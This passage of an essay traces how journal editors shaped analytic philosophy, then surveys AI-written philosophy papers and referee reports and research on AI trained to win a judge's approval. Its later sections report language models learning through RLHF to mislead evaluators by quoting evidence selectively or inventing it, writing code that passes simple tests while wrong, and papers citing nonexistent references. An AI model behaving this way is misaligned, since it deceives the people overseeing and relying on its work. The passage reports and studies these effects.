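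The editor responsible seems to have been Robert Cumming, who took over in 1958. He inherited an immense backlog and refused to accept new papers until the journal had printed it, which would explain why his choices showed only four years later. His role is surprising because his colleague Arthur Danto recalled that he had no particular interest in analytic papers and that his heroes were Husserl, Heidegger and Sartre, leading figures in existentialism and phenomenology, which studies how things appear in experience. In Danto's account, Cumming imposed "the highest standards". Katzav suggests that Cumming may have shared some phenomenologists' dislike of speculation, or that younger colleagues already influenced the journal. Danto and two others became editors in 1964. The journal had published nine phenomenological or existentialist papers in the three years before that, and published at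 most two in the next four.

The idealist T. M. Knox founded *The Philosophical Quarterly* in 1950, and at first it was open to speculative work. It became essentially an analytic journal in 1957, when A. D. Woozley, who had answered Malcolm with the example of the nervous exam student, took over as editor. *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* stayed open to several approaches until 1980, when its founder died and was replaced by Roderick Chisholm, whose definition of knowledge Gettier had criticised.

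Each of these four journals changed soon after it got new editors, and the last changed more than thirty years after the first. A general change of opinion would probably have affected them all at about the same time. Katzav found no journal run by analytic philosophers between 1925 and 1969 that was open to speculative work.

This is good evidence, though weaker than an experiment, because nobody assigned the editors at random. A department that already prefers analytic philosophy will tend to appoint analytic editors, so the new editor and the new content may both result from an earlier shift in the department's preferences. The dates also depend on what one measures. Weatherson's chapter *History* dates the decline of historical work in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* to around 1990, a decade after Chisholm arrived, and raises the possibility that a later editor was responsible.

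### *Mind* under Moore and Ryle

Earlier in the century, analytic philosophers had been the outsiders. Weatherson was astounded by how much idealism dominated the journals before the First World War and how prominent it remained between the wars. In 1905, *Mind* published Russell's "On Denoting" between two articles that Weatherson's model classifies as idealist. Weatherson (2022) lists realism's rise from the fringe to the mainstream as one of the main trends in his data. A blog post about his graphs, *A big-data contribution to the history of philosophy* (2020), dates idealism's steep decline from 1925.

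Moore had edited *Mind* since 1921 and decided more or less alone what to print. Katzav and Vaesen hold him responsible for the change in what it published. They found only three full-length papers from between 1926 and 1940 in favour of absolute idealism, the view that reality is a single mind-like whole, and none in favour of the rival view that it is a community of minds. Papers that used psychological analysis to address philosophical problems fell from at least twelve in the four years 1920–23 to eight in the fourteen years 1926–39.

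Weatherson, by contrast, has the impression that Moore, unlike the next generation of editors, didn't steer *Mind* towards his own kind of work. Both descriptions could be correct, because an editor can stop printing a rival school's defenders and fill the space with history and various kinds of realism, as Moore did. The two studies also measure different things. In 1930 *Mind* published long discussions of the idealist McTaggart, but only critical ones. A model based on vocabulary may well count such papers as idealist, whereas Katzav and Vaesen counted only papers that supported idealism.

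Two leading idealists, F. H. Bradley and James Ward, died in 1924 and 1925, so some of the decline might have happened under any editor. Katzav and Vaesen reply that younger idealists kept publishing in other British journals.

Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, took over *Mind* in 1947, and there is more direct evidence that he shaped the journal. His successor, D. M. Hamlyn, reported Ryle as saying that he tended not to accept papers on the history of philosophy unless they were about the Greeks. Weatherson's chapter *Early Modern* shows that *Mind* published much less work on early modern philosophers once Ryle arrived. Michael Kremer pointed out to Weatherson that this policy is hard to reconcile with Ryle's own papers on such figures, but an editor may enjoy writing papers of a kind he doesn't want to publish. Ryle also refused to have *Mind* review Ernest Gellner's *Words and Things*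 (1959), a scathing attack on Ryle's kind of philosophy and on Ryle himself. Leiter Reports' *When the Times of London editorialized about the decision of MIND’s editor* (2016) recounts the episode.

Ryle also changed the form of articles. Moore had regularly published papers in two or three instalments, each sometimes more than twenty pages long. Ryle almost never printed a paper whose total length was much more than twenty pages, and he published many short discussion notes. Katzav and Vaesen tentatively suggest that this encouraged a combative style, in which authors mainly answer one another's objections. If so, page limits may have helped to produce the counterexample-and-repair loop, although Gettier's paper appeared in *Analysis* rather than Ryle's *Mind*.

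Ryle still influenced what *Mind* published after he stopped editing it. According to Weatherson's *Trans-Atlantic Philosophy*, he left in 1971 with so many accepted papers waiting that the journal spent the next two years printing them.

But one large change in the 1950s went well beyond *Mind*. Many British philosophers took up *ordinary-language philosophy*, which tries to resolve philosophical problems by looking closely at how people use words. They wrote in the plain style that Weatherson's model misclassified as a new subject. In *Ordinary Language*, the topic has an average share of 11.4% in the *Proceedings of the Aristotelian Society*, which published invited papers and which Ryle did not edit, compared with 6.0% in the *Philosophical Review*. These figures are rough. The topic peaks in 1884, long before the movement began, so it must also include older articles that use similar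 words. Still, the figures suggest that Ryle was encouraging a style that British philosophers were adopting anyway.

### Whether analytic philosophers won the argument

Better arguments might explain the rise of analytic philosophy, but Katzav and Vaesen could not find a decisive debate in the examples G. J. Warnock gave. Warnock claimed in 1976 that a new orthodoxy had emerged from debates between rival schools in *Mind* in the 1930s. One of his examples was a limited dispute about using the new logic to analyse ordinary sentences. In the other, Ryle attacked R. G. Collingwood's treatment of an argument for God's existence. Collingwood replied in private letters, where he wrote that no editor would consider publishing his answer.

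Katzav makes a similar claim about all of 1920 to 1960. Critics most often objected that speculative philosophy concerned matters beyond any possible evidence. Several speculative philosophers replied that they treated their theories as fallible and open to evidence, and as far as Katzav can tell, the critics never answered them. W. T. Stace called speculative claims "probably bad, poor, amateurish science" without giving an argument. The verification principle was the best-known attempt to make the critics' objection precise. Church refuted Ayer's revised version of it in 1949, a year after the *Philosophical Review* began to turn away from speculation.

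If Katzav is right, analytic philosophers excluded speculative philosophy without refuting it. But people can have good reasons to abandon an approach that nobody has refuted. They may see another method getting results, or tire of one that doesn't, and they often change their minds in seminars that leave no record. Scott Soames argues that American philosophers already valued logic and precision before 1950, which would have made them easy to win over to analytic philosophy. Katzav and Vaesen answer that speculative and critical philosophers knew they disagreed about what philosophy was for.

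Age is a weak explanation for the change. Apart from John Rawls and John Ladd, the analytic philosophers whose work filled the *Philosophical Review* around 1950 were not junior, and several had studied with Moore or Wittgenstein in the 1930s or earlier. *Philosophical Studies*, a new analytic journal, was very thin in its first years, so there was probably no backlog of young analytic philosophers waiting to publish.

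Hiring also changed abruptly, mainly because departments hired far fewer non-analytic philosophers. Katzav (2023), in *To what extent can institutional control explain the dominance of analytic philosophy?*, used Jonathan Strassfeld's database of appointments at eleven leading American departments. Between 1945–49 and 1950–54, analytic appointments rose only from 18 to 22, while non-analytic ones fell from 27 to 8. There were still non-analytic philosophers to hire. Columbia, Yale and Chicago awarded 124 of the 199 doctorates from ten of these departments in 1956–60, and many of their students still seem to have been writing non-analytic theses, though Katzav had to judge this from titles and supervisors.

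Migration from Europe, which began in the 1930s, brought influential logical positivists to America, but only a few, and it also brought phenomenologists, existentialists and neo-Kantians. University expansion created jobs without determining who would get them. Membership of the American Philosophical Association rose from 1,248 in 1950 to 2,725 in 1970, which greatly increased the influence of whoever controlled hiring at the start. *The Binary of American Philosophy*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, reports Strassfeld's finding that elite departments came to hire mostly their own graduates. That could have spread Harvard's kind of philosophy even if nobody meant to exclude other kinds. Some scholars also blame McCarthyism, the anti-communist campaign that put politically engaged philosophers at risk, but it began to affect universities only in about 1949.

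Speculative philosophers may also have simply sent their papers elsewhere, and this is harder to rule out. In 1947, the year before the *Philosophical Review* changed, Paul Weiss founded *The Review of Metaphysics*, which welcomed speculative work. Some authors may have left for the new journal before anyone rejected them, and others probably stopped submitting once they saw what the *Philosophical Review* was printing. The editors would still be indirectly responsible for the second group's decision. Submission records would help to separate these possibilities, but neither Katzav nor Vaesen cites any.

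### How much the editors caused

Editors almost certainly caused much of the change within their own journals. The dates fit, there is testimony about Ryle and Cumming, and authors' choices alone could hardly have removed most non-analytic work from the *Journal of Philosophy* in a single year.

The editors' effect on philosophy as a whole is much less certain. Katzav counts only three of ten general philosophy journals in Britain and America that still gave non-analytic papers substantial space by 1959, and none of the three was among the most prestigious. Young philosophers who needed publications had an obvious reason to write analytic papers. But Katzav concedes that the hiring figures could have other explanations, and nobody knows what would have happened if Cornell had hired differently in 1946.

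It is also doubtful that this was drift, because drift is unintended and Ryle seems to have known quite well what he wanted to keep out. He wasn't gaming either, since he presumably thought the result was better philosophy. Drift is also movement away from a target, and the two sides had different targets. The new editors moved the journals towards the target if philosophy should clarify what we already know, but away from it if philosophy should offer an account of the universe and our place in it. Danto thought that Cumming had raised the standard of the *Journal of Philosophy*. Katzav replies that this is perhaps true by analytic standards, which were what the two sides disagreed about.

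Both sides accepted that a philosopher should answer serious objections. If the critics of speculative philosophy ignored its defenders' replies, they failed to meet that standard.

Drift better describes what may have happened to the next generation. Students who learned from these journals in the 1960s what a good paper looked like would rarely have seen the alternatives, and had no occasion to choose between them. Their later agreement as philosophers about which papers were good was partly a result of the editors' choices, so it can't show that the editors had chosen well.

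## AI-written papers and referee reports, 2024 to 2026

Until recently, an editor could assume that whoever submitted a philosophy paper had spent weeks or months writing it. That effort limited the number of submissions and was weak evidence that the author thought the idea was worth the trouble. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can in minutes write text that looks like a philosophy paper. Editors and referees now have more to read, and they can infer less from the fact that someone submitted a paper.

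### The *Dialectica* editors' questions

In June 2024, eleven associate editors of the philosophy journal *Dialectica* asked for advice in Daily Nous' *AI Generated Content and Academic Journals*. They suspected that some content they were handling was AI-generated, and the only way they knew to check was to upload it to a website such as GPTZero, which might then use an author's unpublished work to train a commercial product. They also couldn't verify the result, because AI text, unlike plagiarised text, usually has no source to compare it with. They wondered whether it was acceptable to refuse a paper solely because a website put the likelihood of AI authorship above, say, 90%.

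That depends on how accurate the website is. One commenter's employer ran a checker on work by students who had admitted using AI, and described the results as a bit better than a coin toss. Suppose a journal receives 600 papers, 30 of them written by AI, and a checker classifies 60% of each kind correctly. It will flag 18 AI papers and 228 human ones, so humans will have written about 93% of the papers it flags. A checker that catches 97% of AI papers and wrongly flags one human paper in a thousand would flag 29 of the AI papers and probably no more than one human paper.

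Other commenters asked why it would matter if an AI paper passed review. One thought this would reveal a fault in the journal's refereeing, its selectivity or the standards of the subdiscipline. Eric Steinhart suggested it could also mean that the AI is as competent as the humans whose papers pass. Mario Schärli, one of the editors, replied that they were worried about people falsely claiming to have written a paper. A false claim could mislead hiring committees even if the paper is good.

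### An ethics paper with invented references

In August 2025 the *Journal of Medical Ethics* published an article by Alexis Demas against the Enhanced Games, an Olympic-style competition that allows performance-enhancing drugs. In March 2026 Arandjelović argued in *Against moral panic and citation fiction*, published in *Bioethics*, that the article's reasoning was weak and its treatment of risk and autonomy inconsistent. He also alleged that some of its references were fabricated and that others did not support the claims they were cited for, which he took as signs of AI involvement.

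Udo Schuklenk wrote an editorial in the same issue, and *Trust, Trouble, and Generative Slip-Ups in Academic Philosophy* (Gibson 2026) quotes it at length. Schuklenk said that Wiley, which publishes *Bioethics*, had an automated reference check that would have stopped the paper before it reached a referee. He was surprised that the BMJ Group, which publishes the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, either had no such check or had not used it.

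The *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted the article in July 2026. In its notice, reproduced in Information for Practice's *Retraction* (2026), the journal confirms that references cited in support of the arguments do not exist, and attributes them to undeclared AI use. It did not establish that AI wrote the article. The author told the journal that the text was their own and that AI had only helped them understand the sources. Leiter Reports' *Journal of Medical Ethics retracts article with fake AI-generated references* (2026) calls the case a fraud, while the journal calls it a form of misrepresentation and blames inadequate oversight. If the author's account is true, this was carelessness rather than gaming, which would require knowing that the references were false.

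The reasons given for the retraction don't explain how the article passed review. Arandjelović found it worrying that apparently no referee, editor or reader had noticed the false citations. Referees may not have looked them up, especially if the article's line of argument was familiar and not very controversial, as Gibson says.

Anyone can check whether a reference exists, but few other questions about a philosophy paper can be settled so easily. Arandjelović also complained about the quality of the reasoning, which the notice does not mention. If the same arguments had come with genuine references, they would have passed Wiley's reference check, and the referees would have had to judge their quality.

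The BMJ Group retracted a second ethics paper, on the use of AI in the pharmaceutical industry. According to the notice on Information for Practice, this paper too cited nonexistent references, and there was evidence that someone had manipulated the peer review. Retraction Watch's *Ethics journal retracts paper by high school student* (2026) reports that the publisher declined to say how the review was manipulated. It also cites an estimate that one in 277 papers indexed in PubMed, a database of medical research, contains fabricated references.

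### What philosophers report seeing

Most of the evidence from philosophy journals is anecdotal. In Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?*, an associate professor describes refereeing a paper for a good general journal and becoming convinced within twenty minutes that AI had written most or all of it. The editor was less sure, so the professor had to write comments for someone who might not have written the paper.

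As an editor, Kenny Easwaran has suspected about a dozen submissions of being AI-written, and he found only one of them promising enough to send to a referee. He recognised another only after the referee had reported on it, and he apologised to the referee. In some of the papers, a formalism was carefully set up but never used, or a promised argument was missing. About half of them seemed to argue that AI systems cannot know things or give testimony.

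Daniel Greco, who reviewed Williamson's book on overfitting, has seen papers he suspected were written by AI, both as an editor and as a referee. They went on for pages without saying much or had other serious faults, so he could recommend rejection without mentioning AI, and he has never had to decide what to do about a good one.

These reports suggest that experienced readers can recognise bad AI papers. They are much weaker evidence about good ones, because a paper that reads well may never make an editor suspicious. Another commenter, who also referees, had begun to suspect that many submissions involve substantial AI help that nobody can identify. The reports also cover only submissions up to mid-2026, and the systems keep improving. Greco thinks AI is already producing mathematical results that deserve publication, but he is unsure whether philosophy will follow, because its standards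 may be too loose to train AI on in the same way.

The evidence about referees is thinner still. In Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals*, a doctoral student described two reports on a paper. The first was detailed and positive, and recommended that the author revise and resubmit. The second recommended rejection, and the journal rejected the paper. Someone who later read the first report thought it sounded like AI, and a couple of detectors flagged it, though the student knew that detectors are unreliable. Daniel Weltman wrote in a comment that he was 95% sure AI had generated one of the reports he had received, but neither case is proven.

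One commenter tested Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model that Anthropic has since replaced, on a rough draft of about 5,000 words that he knew lacked a whole section on a major literature. Its assessment missed the gap, raised a couple of trivial worries, one based on a misunderstanding, and called the paper publishable after minor revisions. This was a single trial with a simple request, and another commenter replied that such models do better at narrow tasks, such as checking whether a particular argument is valid. Weltman asked for examples of subtle errors that a model had caught. He had not found good uses himself but thought he might be using the models wrongly.

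Publishers have different rules on how referees may use AI. Oxford Academic forbids them to upload any part of a manuscript to a generative AI tool. Elsevier forbids them to use AI to assess a paper or even to polish the wording of their own report, while Taylor & Francis allows polishing. Brian Weatherson gave a reason for a strict rule, which is that if journals allowed referees to use AI as a second check, too many might let it write the whole report, and the average report could get worse even if some improved.

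### The measurements at *Organization Science*

No philosophy journal seems to have published figures on AI-written papers or referee reports. The best figures come from *Organization Science*, a management journal. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 6,957 papers first submitted to the journal between January 2021 and February 2026, along with 10,389 referee reports, 79% of the total.

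They report that submissions were 42% higher in January 2024 to November 2025 than in January 2022 to November 2023. They describe this as a rise after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but the earlier period already includes ChatGPT's first year. The number of papers with little or no detectable AI writing fell, so all the growth came from papers with more of it.

Gartenberg and colleagues detected AI writing with Pangram, a program trained to tell human text from AI text, which scores each passage from 0 to 1. They mostly scored abstracts, and reported only trends across many papers because no detector is fully reliable for a single one. They used the two years before ChatGPT as a control, and Pangram classified nearly all the abstracts from that period as human. An independent test in 2025 found that an earlier version of Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than one human text in a thousand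 and missed between 0.5% and 4% of AI texts.

That is far better than the checkers the *Dialectica* editors were worried about, but the score doesn't show how much an author relied on AI. Pangram can't detect AI help with background research or coding. Gartenberg and colleagues used AI to outline sections of their own article and improve its phrasing, then revised it heavily by hand. It scored 8.8%, which counts as human. An abstract's score can also be a poor guide to the full paper. When they scored the full text of about 230 papers, some with low-scoring abstracts contained a lot of AI writing, and the reverse also happened.

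They then compared the scores with what the editors decided about papers submitted after ChatGPT's release:

| AI score of abstract | Papers | Readability | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 0.04 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | −0.33 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | −0.61 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | −1.27 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Readability here is the Flesch Reading Ease score, in standard deviations from the average. The score falls as sentences and words get longer, so it measures how hard a text is to read, not the quality of its ideas. High-scoring abstracts also contained more jargon, but fewer passive verbs and less hedging.

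Editors invited revisions of papers with an AI score under 15% more than three times as often as those with a score over 70%. They probably did not know which papers were AI-written, so this looks like independent evidence that those papers were worse. But people with weak papers may be more likely to rely on AI, so it doesn't show that using AI made the papers worse. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the AI score no longer had a statistically significant effect on the decision. This suggests that much of the difference may come from who uses AI heavily.

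Gartenberg and colleagues also found evidence that career incentives contributed. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas introduced a ranking of business schools based on publications in a list of journals that includes *Organization Science*. Some schools then published much more in those journals. The researchers matched 48 such schools with 48 others that had similar records before 2005. After ChatGPT's release, monthly submissions rose by about 0.1 papers per school more in the first group than in the second. All of the extra papers scored above 15% for AI. The classification of schools is rough, but the result is what one would expect if authors used an easier way of writing to get more of the publications their schools reward.

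Lamar Pierce, one of the study's authors and the journal's editor-in-chief, doesn't blame junior researchers for this. In WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals*, he says universities should judge people on their best few papers. He concedes that many public universities count publications because they worry that judgements of quality will be biased.

More than 30% of recent referee reports also contained some AI writing. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reports on the same paper, allowing for each referee's usual habits. Reports with higher AI scores were much harder to read, and emphasised theory more and data less. The researchers found little evidence that these reports changed editors' decisions, and think editors probably ignored them and relied on their own judgement or on the other referees.

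So far the journal has mostly kept such papers out, since nearly all the articles it published scored under 15%. To do this, it increased its senior editors from about 30 to 60 and its deputy editors from six to eleven. A philosophy journal might find this harder. Gartenberg and colleagues scored some papers section by section and found that AI writing was especially common in introductions, theory and discussion. A philosophy paper consists almost entirely of these, and it usually has no data for a sceptical referee to ask about.

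### Whether it matters who wrote a paper

Eva, Hadsell and Huitt, in *Publishing Robots*, argue that if AI can write an excellent philosophy paper, journals should strongly consider publishing it, because a journal's main purpose is to spread excellent philosophy. In their example, Bob wakes up to find that he has written an excellent paper in his sleep. He sends it to a journal, whose referees and editors unanimously accept it before they read his cover letter explaining how he wrote it. They expect most people would say that the journal should still publish it. They also argue that if Bob's publications mislead a hiring committee about his abilities, that is the committee's problem.

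They propose that each AI paper should have at least one human sponsor, who checks its citations and vouches for its quality. They also propose that journals should limit how many AI papers they consider, for example to one a year from each sponsor. They don't claim that AI can write such papers yet, and when they wrote the draft, they doubted that it would soon.

The blog Inframethodology (2026) rejects their view of what journals are for. It argues that good ideas and discoveries will circulate anyway, through working papers, talks and emails, so publication must do something more than spread them.

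Eric Schwitzgebel makes a different objection, quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* in July 2026. Readers have limited time and can't fully assess every argument, so they need evidence about which ones deserve attention. Knowing that an expert wrote a text gives them such evidence, even if an AI could have produced the same words. He also argues that experts choose words with a sensitivity they may not be aware of, and that someone reviewing and approving an AI draft easily settles for a word that is only roughly right. For these reasons he thinks journals should reject AI-written submissions, though he doesn't object to every use of AI in writing.

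Schwitzgebel and his colleagues once trained an AI system on Daniel Dennett's work, and Eva and colleagues report that experts on Dennett had difficulty telling its answers from his. This supports Schwitzgebel's argument in one way, because information about where a text came from is more useful if even experts can't tell from the text alone. But the same difficulty makes a ban on AI papers harder to enforce.

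Two commenters replied that publication already provides the evidence Schwitzgebel wants. One of them, Dale Miller, agreed that human authorship is a useful sign when he finds an unpublished paper online. But if the paper has appeared in *Ethics*, he said, that is such strong evidence of its worth that the author hardly matters. A commenter called "Grumpy Logician" answered that even top journals publish papers of greatly varying quality, and that authors have usually thought about their topics more deeply than any referee. Miller granted that he would rather read a philosopher he respects than a stranger, but he was less sure that he should prefer a paper by an unknown human to one by an AI.

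Bob's example can't settle this, because it stipulates that his paper is excellent. A real journal knows only that its referees liked a paper, and how much that shows depends on the quality of the submissions as well as on the referees. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of human papers and 1% of AI papers are good:

| Referees accept | Accepted human papers that are good | Accepted AI papers that are good |
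|---|---|---|
| 80% of good papers, 10% of weak ones | 47% | 7% |
| 95% of good papers, 1% of weak ones | 91% | 49% |

With these numbers, Schwitzgebel is right that authorship still matters after publication, even when referees are very accurate. Miller would be right if referees almost never accepted weak papers, or if AI papers became as good as human ones. Either change would also strengthen Eva and colleagues' case, because a ban would then keep out good papers without making acceptance a better sign of quality.

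Referee approval can become less informative even if the referees don't change. With the same numbers, if a journal with the less accurate referees receives equal numbers of human and AI papers and can't tell them apart, the share of good papers among those it accepts falls from 47% to 32%. The editors' initial screening at *Organization Science* matters so much because it changes the mix of papers that referees see.

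Some of the harm falls on readers. A commenter who had asked Claude to continue a half-written paper noticed that he no longer assumed difficult passages made sense, whereas with a human author he had usually trusted that working through them would be worthwhile. Levy's account of charitable reading predicts this reaction, which could also harm human authors if readers start to suspect every difficult paper.

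### Rules that depend on honesty

Schwitzgebel's proposal and the sponsorship scheme both require journals to know which papers AI wrote. Eli Alshanetsky agrees with Schwitzgebel about the value of expert wording, but thinks a ban would rely on pledges and on editors' sense of what human writing sounds like unless there were a public way to verify authorship. That would favour established authors whose word people trust, and disadvantage unknown ones, including people writing in a second language. It would also weaken anonymous review.

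Asking authors to disclose AI use doesn't seem to work well either. A commenter cited a study by He and Bu in which only 76 of 75,000 papers disclosed it. Statistical Modeling's *Can peer review survive unrestricted AI use by reviewers?* makes the same complaint about a machine learning conference that required referees to disclose any use of AI, and argues that people treat such a rule as a suggestion. Under the sponsorship scheme, an honest sponsor would face a quota and perhaps receive less credit, while someone who claimed to have written the paper would avoid both. The scheme might therefore mostly attract people curious about AI philosophy and do little about those who want another publication.

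Brian Earp, editor-in-chief of *JME Practical Bioethics*, is preparing a special issue on doing ethics with AI, including debate over when, if ever, journals should publish work that AI has substantially generated.

Others want to use AI to handle the extra submissions. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, a 2026 article in *Management Science*, proposes using a trained language model as a journal's first reviewer. Although Eva and colleagues are open to AI authors, they oppose leaving the reviewing entirely to AI. They fear that AI philosophy would then develop its own jargon and concerns, and lose touch with the questions that human philosophers care about.

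## AI systems optimised against a judge's approval

Developers already train or select AI systems to win the approval of a *judge*, which can be a person or a model. Philosophers also adapted to their referees and editors, but slowly, and nobody could measure whether their work improved as a result. With AI, researchers can control how strongly they optimise a system for approval, and on some tasks they can check whether the approved answers are right.

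### Training on approval and keeping the best draft

Developers usually collect a limited number of human choices between pairs of answers, because asking people to rate every answer during training would be slow and expensive. They use these choices to train a *reward model*, a program that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. They then gradually adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

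Another method, *best-of-n sampling*, does not change the language model. The model generates n drafts, the reward model scores each one, and the developer keeps the draft with the highest score. A philosopher would do the same by writing a thousand versions of a paper and submitting the one that a simulated referee scored highest.

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens when either method goes too far. They could not afford enough human ratings, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* a large reward model took the place of people, and its scores counted as the truth by stipulation. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimised against the smaller ones. For best-of-n sampling, the true reward followed this curve:

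true reward = d(a − bd)

Here d is the distance from the original model, a is how fast the true reward rises at first, and b is how quickly the judge's errors reduce the gain. Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.1. The true reward is 1.6 at d = 2, peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, and falls back to 1.6 at d = 8. At d = 10 the whole gain is gone, and beyond that the chosen answers are worse than the original model's. With RLHF the formula is different, d(a − b log d), but the curve also rises and then falls.

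The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. In best-of-n sampling, d depends only on the number of drafts and grows very slowly. A thousand drafts give a d of about 2.4, and 60,000 give about 3.2. Reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion drafts, so the values of a and b above are only for illustration. In the experiments, the true reward started to fall at a much smaller d. Gao and his colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

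Either the errors in the judge's scores were not normally distributed, or optimisation had reached a kind of answer that the judge scored wrongly. Normally distributed noise cannot explain the fall, because it only makes the improvements smaller.

The three researchers could see the true reward start to fall only because they had stipulated what it was. A developer who trains a system on philosophers' ratings sees only the judge's score, which keeps rising after the true reward has started to fall.

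More ratings help, but with diminishing gains. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove in a simplified model that the best achievable gain grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By their formula, doubling the best gain possible with 1,000 comparisons would take about 8 trillion comparisons, even if all of them were relevant to the question at hand. The same curve fitted their experiments well, with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, although another large reward model stood in for people. Expert ratings of philosophical arguments are scarce, and Cooper and colleagues' collection covers only 951 critiques.

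### When wrong answers become more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect on people. They trained small language models on two tasks with known answers. In one, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem. The researchers then recruited 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, and ten students who could program. These evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and they earned more when they were right.

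For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers and the other on people's judgements in this specific task.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
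| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy. The last column covers only questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase must come from how it presented its wrong answers. The trained models quoted evidence selectively or made it up, and some of their arguments were coherent but false.

In the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because a pilot study had shown that people check a program with two or three simple tests. After training, the model wrote programs that were partly wrong but passed every test the evaluators devised. Similarly, a definition of knowledge with a clause for each published counterexample may handle all of them and still be wrong.

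Nobody asked the model to mislead anyone. Training reinforced whatever scored well, so this is a clear case of drift. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that is nearly perfect at recognising when models sabotaged by researchers are producing flawed programs, but it did no better than chance on their own models.

These were small models, and three minutes is very little time for a passage of that length. A journal referee has weeks but still has no answer sheet, and in philosophy nobody could have filled in the last column of the table.

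### A model that judged its own moral arguments

In a more recent experiment that comes closer to philosophy, *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested whether rewarding a model for good moral arguments would improve its moral judgement. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic works of literature and told a small Google model to argue about each one from the standpoint of a given ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. The model wrote eight arguments at a time, then judged their quality itself by comparing every pair in both orders, which made 56 verdicts. Training then made it more likely to write arguments like the winners.

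The researchers tested the judge on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had already rated. When it gave the same verdict whichever argument came first, it agreed with the human raters 78.5% of the time, and 93.3% where their preference was strongest. But it gave no stable verdict on a third of the pairs, and its overall preferences matched its scores for rhetoric more often than its scores for logic.

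Training made the model use "must" and "should" much more often, and "because" and "even if" less often. Words of necessity did more to help an argument win than any other stylistic feature the researchers measured.

The model also became more consistent. Before training, reversing the order of two options changed its verdict in 14.3% of the difficult cases, and afterwards in 6.6%. On everyday requests for advice, the share of indirect answers fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. But its judgement did not improve. Given one party's account of a dispute, it sided with that party about as often as before. It accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often. On a test of choosing the right moral of a fable from five options, its accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

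The fall was only three points, in a small model, but a reader who took consistency and confidence as signs of good judgement would have thought the model had improved a good deal. Consistency was also easy to get without training. When the researchers just put four worked examples in the prompt, reversals fell to 2.1%, but the model accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases, up from about 5%.

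### Research papers put before reviewers

Developers have also submitted AI-written research to human reviewers, mostly in machine learning. In 2025 the company Sakana submitted three papers by its system AI Scientist-v2 for blind review at a conference workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. That year Intology also announced that ACL, a leading conference on language processing, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, although people had helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

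Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that such acceptances show little, partly because outsiders don't know how many papers the company tried. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits twenty has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

For a stricter test, they found two teams with unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, gave each team's research question to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked members of the original teams to grade the agent's paper. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. The agents did all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments. The reviewers gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

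The agents' responses to criticism are more relevant here than their scores. Each agent could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never accepted one and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. One went through ten rounds of review and revision and got a "weak reject" every time. Neither agent changed its basic approach after the first ten hours. One of the human reviewers called the result "dense and heavily hedged". Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misreported experiments to make their conclusions look better.

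The experiment covered only two projects, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. The reviewers had also already answered the same questions in their own way. The agents responded to criticism as it arrived, but nobody had trained them against these reviewers, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about what such training would do.

### Proofs that a computer can check

OpenAI's recent mathematics shows the difference a strict check makes. In October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according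 to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

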